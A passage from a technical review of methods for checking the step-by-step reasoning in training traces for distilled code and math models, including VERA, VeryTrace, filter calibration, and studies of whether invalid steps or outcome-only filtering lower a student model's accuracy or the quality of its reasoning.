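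### VERA

Li and colleagues designed their own method, VERA, to avoid these problems. In the first stage, a judge with access to web search reads the task, the reasoning and the code. It can look up technical claims, such as what a library function does, before it gives the reasoning a score r from 1 to 10. In the second stage, the judge rates from 0 to 1 how ambiguous the task is (a) and how well the reasoning handles the ambiguity (h). VERA combines the three numbers as follows:

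p = (r − 1) / 9

δ = a × min(2h − 1, 0) if a is at least 0.4, otherwise 0

final score = max(p + δ, 0)

How a trace handles ambiguity can only lower its score, which happens when it is overconfident on a vague task. The trace with the invented R settings got r = 6, so p = 0.556. With a = 0.5 and h = 0.2, the penalty should be 0.3 and the final score 0.256, but Li and colleagues report 0.466. Both scores are below the midpoint, so VERA counts the trace as flawed either way.

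The next table shows the chance that each method scores a randomly chosen sound trace above a randomly chosen flawed one. Random scoring would give 0.50.

| Task | Best of six other methods | VERA without search | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions (CoderEval) | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Changing real projects (SWE-bench) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Summarizing code | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Finding bugs | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

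Search accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, VERA does no better than chance on SWE-bench, though that set has only 21 sound traces, so its figures could easily be off by 0.1. The ambiguity penalty adds less, and Li and colleagues chose its 0.4 threshold using the same four datasets.

These scores are too low to rely on VERA alone to choose which traces to keep. VERA ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current reasoning model would probably do better. The CoderEval result is also weak evidence about filtered data, because the human labels in that set match the test results exactly, so any method that could predict whether the code fails would score well. The bug-finding result is more encouraging. VERA separated sound reasoning from flawed reasoning (0.72) better than right verdicts from wrong ones (0.64), so it must have detected something about the reasoning beyond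 whether the verdict was right.

### Translating a trace into checkable steps

The third approach replaces as much judgement as possible with computation. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite each trace in a small formal language. A COMPUTE step contains an expression that a computer can evaluate. A DEDUCE step draws a conclusion by a named rule, an ASSUME step introduces a premise from the problem, and a CONCLUDE step gives the answer. Every step also lists the facts and earlier steps it relies on.

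They tested the method on mathematics, robot planning and family relationships, not on code, but the fence problem shows how it works. Slightly simplified, a correct trace would become:

```
fact_1: L = 12
fact_2: d = 3
fact_3: there is a post at each end

step_1  COMPUTE  gaps = L // d
        premises: fact_1, fact_2    update: gaps = 4
step_2  DEDUCE   there is one more post than there are gaps
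        premises: fact_3            rule: direct
step_3  COMPUTE  posts = gaps + 1
        premises: step_1, step_2    update: posts = 5
```

To check step_3, the verifier first confirms that its premises, step_1 and step_2, come earlier in the trace. If step_3 had cited step_4, the verifier would have rejected the trace, because a step can't depend on a later one. The verifier then evaluates gaps + 1 using the current value of gaps, 4, and compares the result with the recorded update, 5.

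The dependency check confirms only that a step's premises exist. The verifier can't compute whether step_2 follows from fact_3, so it sends that question to a language model, along with the premises, the rule and the conclusion. Plans and arguments about algorithms consist largely of such steps. The computer could verify 81% of the COMPUTE steps by itself in Zhong and colleagues' competition mathematics problems, but only 3% in the family relationship problems, which are almost entirely verbal.

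A step can also pass when its arithmetic is correct but its reasoning is wrong. The earlier fence trace contains two errors that cancel. It states that the fence has L // d + 1 gaps and that there are as many posts as gaps. A translator could write these claims as two COMPUTE steps, gaps = L // d + 1 and posts = gaps, and both would pass because both give the recorded value of 5. The final check would probably pass too, because it tests only whether the conclusion follows if all earlier claims are valid. The verifier would catch the error only if the model that listed the problem's constraints had included the relation between posts and gaps.

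### Who checks the translation

The computer verifies the translated trace, but the student trains on the original. If the translator corrects a mistake without flagging it, the verifier approves a sentence that isn't in the training data. For example, the binary search program described earlier returns a position of the target, but not always the first one. Suppose a trace includes the false claim that it returns the first position, and the translator writes only that it returns a position. A computer could prove this weaker claim, but the false one would stay in the training set.

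Zhong and colleagues guard against part of this problem by translating in two stages. In the first, a model sees only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions and constraints. In the second, the model sees the trace and translates it. Because the list is made without the trace, a violation in the trace can't influence which constraints are listed. But the steps have no comparable safeguard, and the same model does the extraction, translation and judging.

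The team had a language model rate 400 of the translations for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 when the verifier reached the right verdict and 7.55 when it reached the wrong one. The gap is so small that a low rating is weak evidence of a wrong verdict.

On ProcessBench's grade-school problems, the whole system accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. The Qwen team's largest process reward model rejected only 2.1% of the sound solutions to those problems, so formal checks do not necessarily reject fewer sound solutions.

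A stricter language can make false alarms more likely. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates mathematical steps into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and uses the results of the checks as labels for a process reward model. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean version cites the theorem in a form the installed library doesn't accept, so the valid step gets a bad label.

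### From step scores to a decision

A developer who has a score for every step still has to decide whether to keep the trace. The usual rules are to take the lowest score, multiply the scores, or average them. Three invented traces show how the rules differ.

| Trace | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, all scored 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 40 steps, all scored 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
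| 39 steps scored 0.99 and one scored 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.97 |

The mean is a poor rule for finding invalid steps, because the one bad step in the last trace barely lowers it. The product is the probability that every step is right, if the scores are accurate and errors are independent. But it ranks the 40-step trace below the 10-step one, even though each step in the longer trace has a better score. The minimum mostly avoids this penalty for length, but one mistakenly low score can give the whole trace a low score, as happened with section headings in CaSE.

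Lightman and colleagues found little difference between choosing solutions by the product of their step scores (78.2% correct answers) and by the minimum (77.6%). They note that the product is slightly biased against long solutions. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the minimum.

In models trained on completion labels, however, each score predicts whether the solution will end correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score from these models works best for choosing among solutions. That doesn't help with a kept trace, since the developer already knows its answer is right.

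### What a 2% error rate does to long traces

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of valid steps, and the developer discards any trace with at least one flag. If the mistakes are independent, a fully valid trace with n steps survives with probability 0.98ⁿ. The filter would therefore reject about 18% of fully valid 10-step traces, 55% of 40-step traces, and 98% of 200-step traces.

In practice, a checker's mistakes tend to cluster. It may wrongly flag ten steps in one trace because of its writing style and none in the next. The filter then loses fewer valid traces than the formula predicts, but the loss still usually grows with trace length.

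These rejections don't make the remaining data any cleaner. Say the checker catches a share s of invalid steps and wrongly flags a share f of valid ones, and each flawed trace contains one invalid step. The filter then multiplies the ratio of flawed to valid traces by

(1 − s)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − f)ⁿ = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

The length n cancels out. With s = 60% and f = 2%, the ratio falls to 41% of its previous value whether the traces have 10 steps or 200, but checking the longer traces discards far more good examples.

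The next table applies these figures to 40-step traces, starting from the 12% flawed share in the invented audit. In the last row, a second checker reviews each flagged step and upholds 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the mistaken ones.

| When the developer discards a trace | Valid traces lost | All traces kept | Flawed share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 100% | 12% |
| After one flag | 55% | 41% | 5.3% |
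| After two flags | 19% | 78% | 9.2% |
| After one flag that the second checker upholds | 8% | 86% | 5.9% |

The second review saves most of the valid traces with little loss of quality, and it adds little work because the second checker reads only the flagged steps. It works less well if both checkers make the same mistakes, so they should differ in model or method.

A strict step filter is more likely to wrongly reject solutions to hard problems, because their traces are usually longer and checkers make more mistakes on them. The Qwen team's largest process reward model wrongly flagged 2% of the sound solutions to ProcessBench's grade-school problems, but 21% of those in its hardest set. The test filter has already reduced the number of hard problems in the data, and a strict step filter would remove many of the examples that remain.

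One remedy is to choose the best-scoring trace for each problem instead of applying one cut-off to the whole dataset. This keeps every problem that has a trace that passes the tests, though on some hard problems even the best trace will be flawed. A developer can also set separate cut-offs for short and long traces, so that each group loses about the same share of valid examples.

### Calibrating a checker

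A checker's score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that 90% of steps with that score are valid. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their large model rated steps somewhat too favourably, so when they used it to label data, they counted a step as wrong if the model assigned more than a 20% probability to its being wrong.

A developer can choose a cut-off by running the checker on a sample of kept traces that people have already labelled. For each possible cut-off, the developer counts the flawed traces the checker catches and the valid ones it rejects. It is best to choose the cut-off on one half of the sample and measure the error rates on the other half, because the error rates will look too low on the traces used to choose it.

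The share of valid traces that a filter loses is easier to measure by counting whole traces than by counting steps. If a checker's mistakes are independent, it can wrongly flag only about one valid step in 1,900 before it loses more than 10% of valid 200-step traces. People would have to label many thousands of steps to confirm a rate that low, but a few hundred traces are enough to estimate the loss directly.

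The catch rate is harder to measure because an ordinary sample contains few flawed traces. The hypothetical audit of 200 traces found 24 flawed ones. If the checker caught 14 of them, its catch rate would be 58%, with a 95% interval of 39% to 76%. The developer can narrow this interval by having people read extra traces from groups where errors are common, such as the hardest problems, and giving those traces less weight in the calculation.

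The developer should also calculate error rates separately for different kinds of step, because labels can be much less consistent on some kinds than on others. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports an example from a system that answers questions by searching for documents. The researchers' labels for 50 traces matched their labelling model's on 84% of steps. But when they compared the labelling model with a stronger one, agreement corrected for chance was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer and only 0.12 on reasoning steps. The second figure comes from a small part of the audit, but a developer of training traces needs to check reasoning steps most.

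After filtering, people should read a fresh sample of the traces that passed. If they found 11 flawed traces in 200, the rate would be 5.5%, with an interval of 3.1% to 9.6%. The rate in the original audit was 12%, with an interval of 8.2% to 17.2%. These intervals overlap slightly, so a precise estimate of the improvement would require larger samples.

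## Does training on invalid steps lower the student's accuracy?

Training on invalid steps can lower the student's accuracy, but often by less than one might expect. Accuracy clearly drops when invalid steps fill much of the training data, when they break the line of argument, or when the problems are too hard for the student to solve without working through the steps. In most experiments, local mistakes in otherwise orderly traces have lowered accuracy only a little.

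The ideal test would train two students on the same problems, correct outputs and writing style, and vary only whether the steps are valid. No published experiment on code generation seems to do exactly this. Most sort the traces by whether the final answer is right, which only roughly indicates whether the steps are valid.

### Training on programs that fail

In a side experiment for OpenCodeReasoning, Ahmad and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on three sets of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to CodeContests problems.

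| Training set | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Solutions that passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Solutions that failed every test | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

The filter lowered the student's LiveCodeBench score by 7.1 points. Part of that loss may come from the size of the training set, since the filter removed two thirds of the examples. But training on the failed solutions gave a score 5.3 points higher than training on an equal number of passing ones, so size can't explain the whole loss.

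Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions came from harder problems. R1 also reasons much longer on hard problems, so the student trained on failures had harder problems and probably longer searches for a solution to learn from. The experiment can't separate the benefit of that harder material from the harm done by the errors. On CodeContests, training on either of the two equal-sized sets gave almost the same score.

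Nobody labelled the reasoning in either set. A program can fail because of a small bug even if the plan behind it is sound, and some of the failed programs may be correct, because the CodeContests tests are unreliable. The result is good evidence that an outcome filter can lower accuracy by removing hard problems, but much weaker evidence about the effect of invalid steps.

Matching passing and failing solutions to the same problem would remove most of the confusion. The successor dataset, *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025), makes this easier because it reports test pass rates for 60% of its examples.

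Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, came closer to a matched comparison. They had Qwen3-4B, with its extended thinking mode off, write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. They then trained separate students on the 22,222 traces with right answers and the 25,778 with wrong ones. The table shows the results with the standard training loss. The mathematics figures are averages over five benchmarks.

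| Student | Mathematics: before | Right answers | Wrong answers | LiveCodeBench: before | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 8.9% | 13.8% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 19.8% | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 5.6% | 29.4% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 17.7% | 21.5% | 21.3% |

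When runs with a second kind of loss are included, the students that learned from wrong answers reached 97.7% of the other students' accuracy in mathematics. When the teacher used its thinking mode, which produces much longer traces, the accuracy gap for Qwen3-4B-Base was 2.1 points.

The wrong-answer set still leans somewhat towards harder problems, which could hide some of the harm. For example, a problem with 14 right answers and two wrong ones contributes 14 traces to the right-answer set and two to the wrong-answer set.

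The students did not simply memorize the wrong answers. On the 3,000 training problems, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from about 13% to 34.6% after training on wrong-answer traces, and to 36.4% after training on right-answer ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn to organize what they already know into sustained, step-by-step work. In support, they report that Qwen3-8B-Base improved about as much when trained only on traces for 444 problems it could already solve at least seven times out of eight as it did with 3,000 random problems.

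### Small slips and broken arguments

A trace with a wrong answer may contain only a small error, as one of Yu and colleagues' examples shows. The problem is to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × … × 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4, or 502. The faulty trace starts its count one term late, writes the product as 3/2 × 4/3 × … × 503/502, and gets 503/2. A student trained on this trace still gets a correct example of cancellation. Yu and colleagues caution that many of their wrong traces are nearly correct in this way, so their conclusion applies best to local errors.

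Right-answer traces can be worse. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, give an example in which a student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin. The choice must include English and at least one mathematics course. There are nine ways:

- With both mathematics courses, there are three choices for the last course.
- With Algebra but not Geometry, there are three ways to pick two of the other three courses.
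- With Geometry but not Algebra, there are again three ways.

The model's trace gets the first case right. It then describes the second as English, Algebra "and another math course", which repeats the first case, and does the same for the third. It adds 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9. An outcome filter would keep this trace and discard the one about the product of fractions.

Chandra and colleagues read ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from each of two teachers. Four of Gemma-2-27B's right-answer traces had fundamental flaws, as did two of a Qwen model's. Six of Gemma's wrong-answer traces and seven of Qwen's had only minor problems. If Gemma's other four wrong-answer traces had serious flaws, its right-answer and wrong-answer sets had the same number of badly flawed traces. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that sorting traces by their answers may barely change the quality of the reasoning.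 That could help explain why students trained on right-answer traces often score about the same as students trained on wrong-answer traces.

To see the effect of worse reasoning, Chandra and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. These solutions contained invented formulas and false lemmas, and all ended in wrong answers. They mixed the flawed solutions with traces that reached right answers, in different proportions, and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

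| Share of completely flawed traces | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Before training, the student solved 12% of the problems without worked examples in the prompt, so training only on flawed traces made it less accurate than it had been. Its initial training loss was between 0.55 and 0.59 on every mixture, so the flawed text was about as predictable to it as the sound text, and unfamiliar writing can't explain the decline.

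When flawed traces made up a quarter of the training data, the student's accuracy was five points lower. With 500 test problems, that is about twice the standard error of the difference. This is the clearest evidence that training on bad reasoning lowers accuracy, but the flawed traces also had wrong answers, which may account for part of the loss.

Errors that disrupt the order of an argument also seem to lower accuracy more than errors within a step. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) tested three changes to the structure of traces: deleting steps, shuffling them, and replacing some with random steps from other correct solutions. All three lowered the student's accuracy far more than changes to the content within steps. A step taken from another correct solution may be true, but it doesn't follow from the step before it. So whether a step follows from the earlier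 ones may matter more for training than whether it is true.

### Text that the student finds easy to learn

Chandra and colleagues found that traces ending in wrong answers can train a student better than human-written solutions. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned small models on human solutions, on Gemma-2-27B's right-answer traces, or on its wrong-answer traces. The exception was Countdown, which has no human solutions. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic.

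| Task | Student | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16% | 36% |
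| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18% | 34% |

Students trained on the wrong-answer traces scored higher than students trained on the human solutions in every comparison. But the model's traces differ from the human solutions in author, wording and amount of detail, as well as correctness. In the last two columns the author is the same, and students trained on the right-answer traces scored higher than those trained on the wrong-answer traces except on GSM8K, where they scored one or two points lower.

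On MBPP, the code benchmark, training on the right-answer traces gives scores two to six points higher. The result comes from only 354 training examples and 200 test tasks. The reported scores are also the highest that each student reached on the test set at any point in training, so all of them are somewhat inflated.

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations for why training on the wrong-answer traces worked. The first is that many of these traces contain mostly sound steps. The second is that a language model's text is easier to learn from because it is closer to what the student would write itself.

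They tested the second explanation by instructing Gemma-2-27B to paraphrase the human solutions, keep them correct and add no new details. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B from 17% to 20% on MATH-500 and Gemma-2-9B from 30% to 37%, the larger model's best result with any of the four training sets. On MBPP, training on the paraphrases gave scores 5 to 18 points higher than training on the originals.

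So wording matters even when the mathematics stays the same, but it is less certain that closeness to the student's own writing is the reason. The paraphrases lowered the base model's perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873, and they may also have made terse solutions easier to follow.

If a person or a very different model rewrites the faulty steps in a trace, the new text may be more accurate but harder for the student to learn. A comparison between original and corrected traces should therefore keep the style the same, to avoid mixing the effect of correctness with the effect of style.

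### False steps before correct answers

An outcome filter keeps examples with correct answers, so the most relevant experiments pair correct answers with invalid steps. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, built such examples for question answering. They used rules to generate short reasoning traces, so they knew whether each step was correct.

In one example, a passage lists the jobs of Morus Hasratyan, and the question is where else he worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The correct trace first classifies the relation between the two jobs as "during", then states that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect trace, Bhambri and colleagues choose a wrong relation and an irrelevant fact, such as a job that ended years earlier. Both traces end with the correct answer, the museum.

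The next table compares students that learned from correct steps, incorrect steps, or answers alone. CoTemp QA contains questions like the one above, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI tests simple reasoning about short stories.

| Task | Student | Answers alone | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
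| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that incorrect steps do not necessarily lower accuracy. The table supports that, but it doesn't show that correctness is irrelevant. Training on correct steps gave higher accuracy in four of the seven comparisons, by 2.7 to 8.2 points. Training on incorrect steps gave higher accuracy in the other three, but one of those differences is three questions out of 376.

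The first column of scores may explain why the results are so mixed. In five of the seven rows, the student did better when trained on answers alone than on correct steps. It could usually find the answer in the passage without the trace, so false steps could do little to lower its accuracy. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that students learn the layout of the trace and ignore its meaning, which would be easy to do on such tasks.

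They also trained students on DeepSeek-R1's long traces for CoTemp QA, keeping those with correct answers. For every student except Qwen3-8B, R1's traces gave the best accuracy, while the short traces with verified steps gave the worst. The verified traces contain little beyond a category and a quotation, so a trace can teach the student very little even if every step in it is valid.

### Problems that need the steps

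False steps should do more harm when the student can't reach the answer without them. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* using iGSM, a program that generates grade-school word problems and records which quantities depend on which. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so any result of 23 or more becomes its remainder after division by 23.

Their worked example provides these facts:

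- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee's ileum count is 18.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. The correct trace calculates one quantity at a time and leaves out the walruses, which aren't needed for the answer.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value modulo 23 |
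|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | Given | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
| Glands per manatee | Same as manatees per marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

A checker accepts a trace only if the trace defines every name before using it, each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes, the arithmetic is right, and the last step defines the quantity in the question. Suppose a trace calculates organs per manatee by adding manatees per marsh to ilea per manatee, when it should add glands per manatee to ilea per manatee. The result is still 16, because manatees per marsh and glands per manatee both happen to be 21. The checker rejects the step anyway, because it uses the wrong quantity.

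Puduppully and colleagues trained small models with 124 million parameters from scratch, on problems with up to 15 operations. They damaged the traces in two ways. In "swapped" data, each problem came with the trace of a different problem. In "shuffled" data, they jumbled all the tokens in the first part of each trace and left the rest intact. They then tested the models on problems of the lengths seen in training and on longer ones.

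| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| All shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

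The model trained on swapped traces solved 82% of problems of familiar length, but the model trained on answers alone solved 88%, so the swapped traces did not help. The 82% average is high because it includes many short problems, which these models can solve without useful written steps. The model trained on swapped traces solved almost every problem of up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. A model that always answers zero gets about 15%, so the swapped-trace model did little better than guessing on the longer problems.

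Light shuffling did not measurably lower accuracy. The two-point lead at 23 operations is noise, since two runs with valid traces differed by about ten points there. The jumbled part still contains the right names and numbers, and the later steps remain readable. Heavier shuffling removed more of the working and severely lowered accuracy. Even so, with 30% of sentences shuffled, the model scored 75% at 15 operations, compared with 25% for the model without traces. None of the traces from the models trained on shuffled sentences passed the checker, so a trace can help a model calculate without being a valid derivation.

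The results on Countdown fit the same pattern. Before training, the models solved none of its problems when given no worked examples. Training on traces with right answers made them roughly twice as accurate as training on traces with wrong answers.

There is a mathematical reason for long problems to be more sensitive. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider a model that learns single steps and then chains T of them together to solve a new task. They prove that

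expected loss on the whole task ≤ C × (sum of the expected losses on the T steps)

where C depends on the length of each step but not on T. The sum can still grow with the number of steps. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which every step's error reaches the final answer, so the growth does occur.

Suppose flawed training data raises a student's error rate from 1% to 2% of steps, and any error makes the final answer wrong. Accuracy would fall from about 95% to 90% on five-step problems, and from about 61% to 36% on 50-step problems. Real models often repair their errors, so the loss would be smaller, but a test set of short problems could easily miss it.

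Valid training traces don't guarantee valid reasoning on harder problems either. After training only on valid traces, Puduppully and colleagues' model gave 2,376 correct answers to problems with 23 operations, but 750 of them (31.6%) came with invalid traces. At 15 operations, the share was 0.5%. About half of the 750 invalid traces had no syntax or arithmetic errors, and the checker rejected them only because they did not match the problem. In 234 cases, a wrong quantity happened to equal the right one or led to the same result. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. If a developer used this model as a teacher, an outcome filter would keep all 750 traces.

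### When stricter selection helps

Hyun, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Reasoning LLMs for Materials Discovery with Physics-Aware Rejection Sampling*, report a filter that improved the student. Their task at Samsung is to read the recipe for a quantum-dot LED, a light source used in displays, and predict its peak efficiency as a percentage. The teacher, Qwen3-235B, writes up to 12 traces per recipe. The filter keeps the first one whose prediction p satisfies three conditions:

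0 ≤ p ≤ 100

|p − measured efficiency| ≤ 1

p ≤ U

Here U is a physical ceiling, based on the share of absorbed light that the device's emitting layer re-emits. If no trace passes, the filter drops the recipe. The team trained Qwen3-32B on the filtered data and compared it with students trained on other selections.

| Selection of traces | Training traces | Average error, in points | Physically impossible predictions |
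|---|---|---|---|
| First trace | 10,000 | 2.001 | 35.8% |
| Random choice from 12 | 10,000 | 1.961 | 35.2% |
| LLM judge's choice from 12 | 10,000 | 1.889 | 35.4% |
| All 12 | 120,000 | 1.984 | 36.6% |
| Physics-aware filter | 7,980 | 1.808 | 27.7% |

The filter reduced the average error by about 10% compared with taking the first trace, even though it left the student with fewer examples. When Hyun and colleagues kept the training set the same size and raised the share of traces that met their tolerance, the student made fewer errors and fewer impossible predictions.

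Despite its name, the filter checks only the predicted number, not the physics in the written steps. A trace with invented chemistry would pass if its prediction was within a point of the measurement. An LLM judge rated the kept traces higher than the unfiltered ones (7.51 out of 10, compared with 5.97). But the filter also dropped about 20% of the recipes, presumably the hardest to predict, and the traces for those may have been worse.

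The row for the LLM judge is better evidence about reasoning, because the judge chose among traces for the same recipes and kept every recipe. Its choices lowered the student's error by 0.07 points compared with random selection. The traces it chose also had slightly more accurate predictions, which may explain part of that small gain.

The difference in what each filter removed may explain why this one succeeded and Ahmad and colleagues' failed. The Samsung recipes all pose the same kind of problem, and the filter kept an example for four fifths of them. The CodeContests filter discarded two thirds of the data and shifted the rest towards easy problems. IBM's ablation, described earlier, doesn't show whether checking the steps themselves would help.

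### Weak and strong students

Most of the reassuring results come from students that were weak at the task before training. Yu and colleagues' four models averaged between 7% and 20% in mathematics before training, and training on almost any orderly trace raised their scores considerably. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base had only 512 right-answer traces to train on, adding five times as many wrong-answer traces raised its average from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of right-answer traces grew.

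A strong student already works in steps, so it has less to gain from the general form of a trace and more to lose from picking up bad habits. Consistent with this idea, Lee and colleagues found that a strong reasoning model became much less accurate after training on traces it had written when given the answer, although every trace ended in the correct answer. They did not check whether the steps were valid.

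Two comparisons suggest that incorrect or unverified training data harms larger students more than smaller ones. In Bhambri and colleagues' experiments on CoTemp QA, incorrect steps helped both small students but hurt the 8-billion-parameter one. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared students trained on verified and unverified versions of the same collection, and found that verification may hurt a 7-billion-parameter student but helps one with 32 billion. Its later collection, OpenThoughts3, uses no verification.

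The pattern is tentative. Yu and colleagues' students show no steady trend with size, and in none of these experiments was a strong student trained on passing programs whose reasoning was known to be valid or invalid. A developer could run a small version of that test. For each of a few hundred problems, people would pick one passing trace with valid steps and one with an uncorrected error, both written by the same teacher and similar in length. The developer would then train one copy of the student on each set. Because each problem would appear once in both sets, the comparison would avoid the main flaw in the OpenCodeReasoning experiment. The developer could also report results separately for short and long problems.

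## What happens to the student's own reasoning

A distilled student's reasoning can get worse while its answers get better, which matters when people read that reasoning, monitor it or train another model on it. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) audited the same student before and after training.

### The medical audit

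The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote step-by-step solutions to training questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Jiang and colleagues kept only the solutions that ended in the right option and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them.

They then audited one trace for each of the 1,273 test questions. A script split each trace into at most 12 steps, at its numbered points or, if it had none, at its paragraphs. The judge, a language model called Kimi-K2.6, received the question, the options, the correct answer and a single step. It never saw the rest of the trace, so a persuasive overall story couldn't sway it. The prompt told it to ignore tone and confidence and to label the facts in the step correct, wrong or uncertain. The measure is

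step-error rate = steps judged wrong / (steps judged wrong + steps judged correct)

| Measure | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer per question | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Accuracy, most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Step-error rate, all questions | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Step-error rate, 784 questions that both versions got right | 22.1% | 37.5% | – |
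| Step-error rate, 207 questions that both got wrong | 49.4% | 74.8% | – |

The fourth row matters most for filtered data, because the student's reasoning got worse even where an outcome filter would have kept both traces.

The student also wrote fewer steps per trace after training, so the rates alone don't show how much the number of wrong steps changed. By the judge's counts, a trace had about 2.4 wrong steps and 5.6 correct ones on average before training, and 3.2 of each afterwards. Wrong steps per trace therefore rose by about a third, while correct steps fell by more than 40%.

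The student's step-error rate was almost three times its teacher's, so copying the teacher's mistakes can't fully explain it. The traces it trained on probably had an error rate even lower than the teacher's 17.3%, because that figure includes questions the teacher got wrong. Traces from a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, raised both the student's 64-answer accuracy and its step-error rate by less, to 78.8% and 41.1%.

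### How reliable the error rates are

A language model's judgments about medical facts could be biased, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit, changing one part at a time. They used 500 questions for each repeat.

| Version of the audit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main audit | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Judge not shown the correct answer | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Writing styles swapped | 26.1% | 47.7% |
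| Traces split into groups of sentences | 60.1% | 77.5% |
| Traces split every fixed number of words | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| GLM-4-32B as judge | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Hunyuan-A13B as judge | 18.2% | 26.0% |
| Clinical expert, 150 steps | 27.4% | 40.7% |

Qwen3-8B often wrote numbered outlines before training and smoother prose afterwards, and a judge might treat the two styles differently. In the style swap, Kimi-K2.6 rewrote the outlines as prose and the prose as outlines, and the gap remained. However, Kimi-K2.6 was also the judge, so this isn't an independent check. Length doesn't explain the result either, since a gap of 17.4 points remained between steps of similar length.

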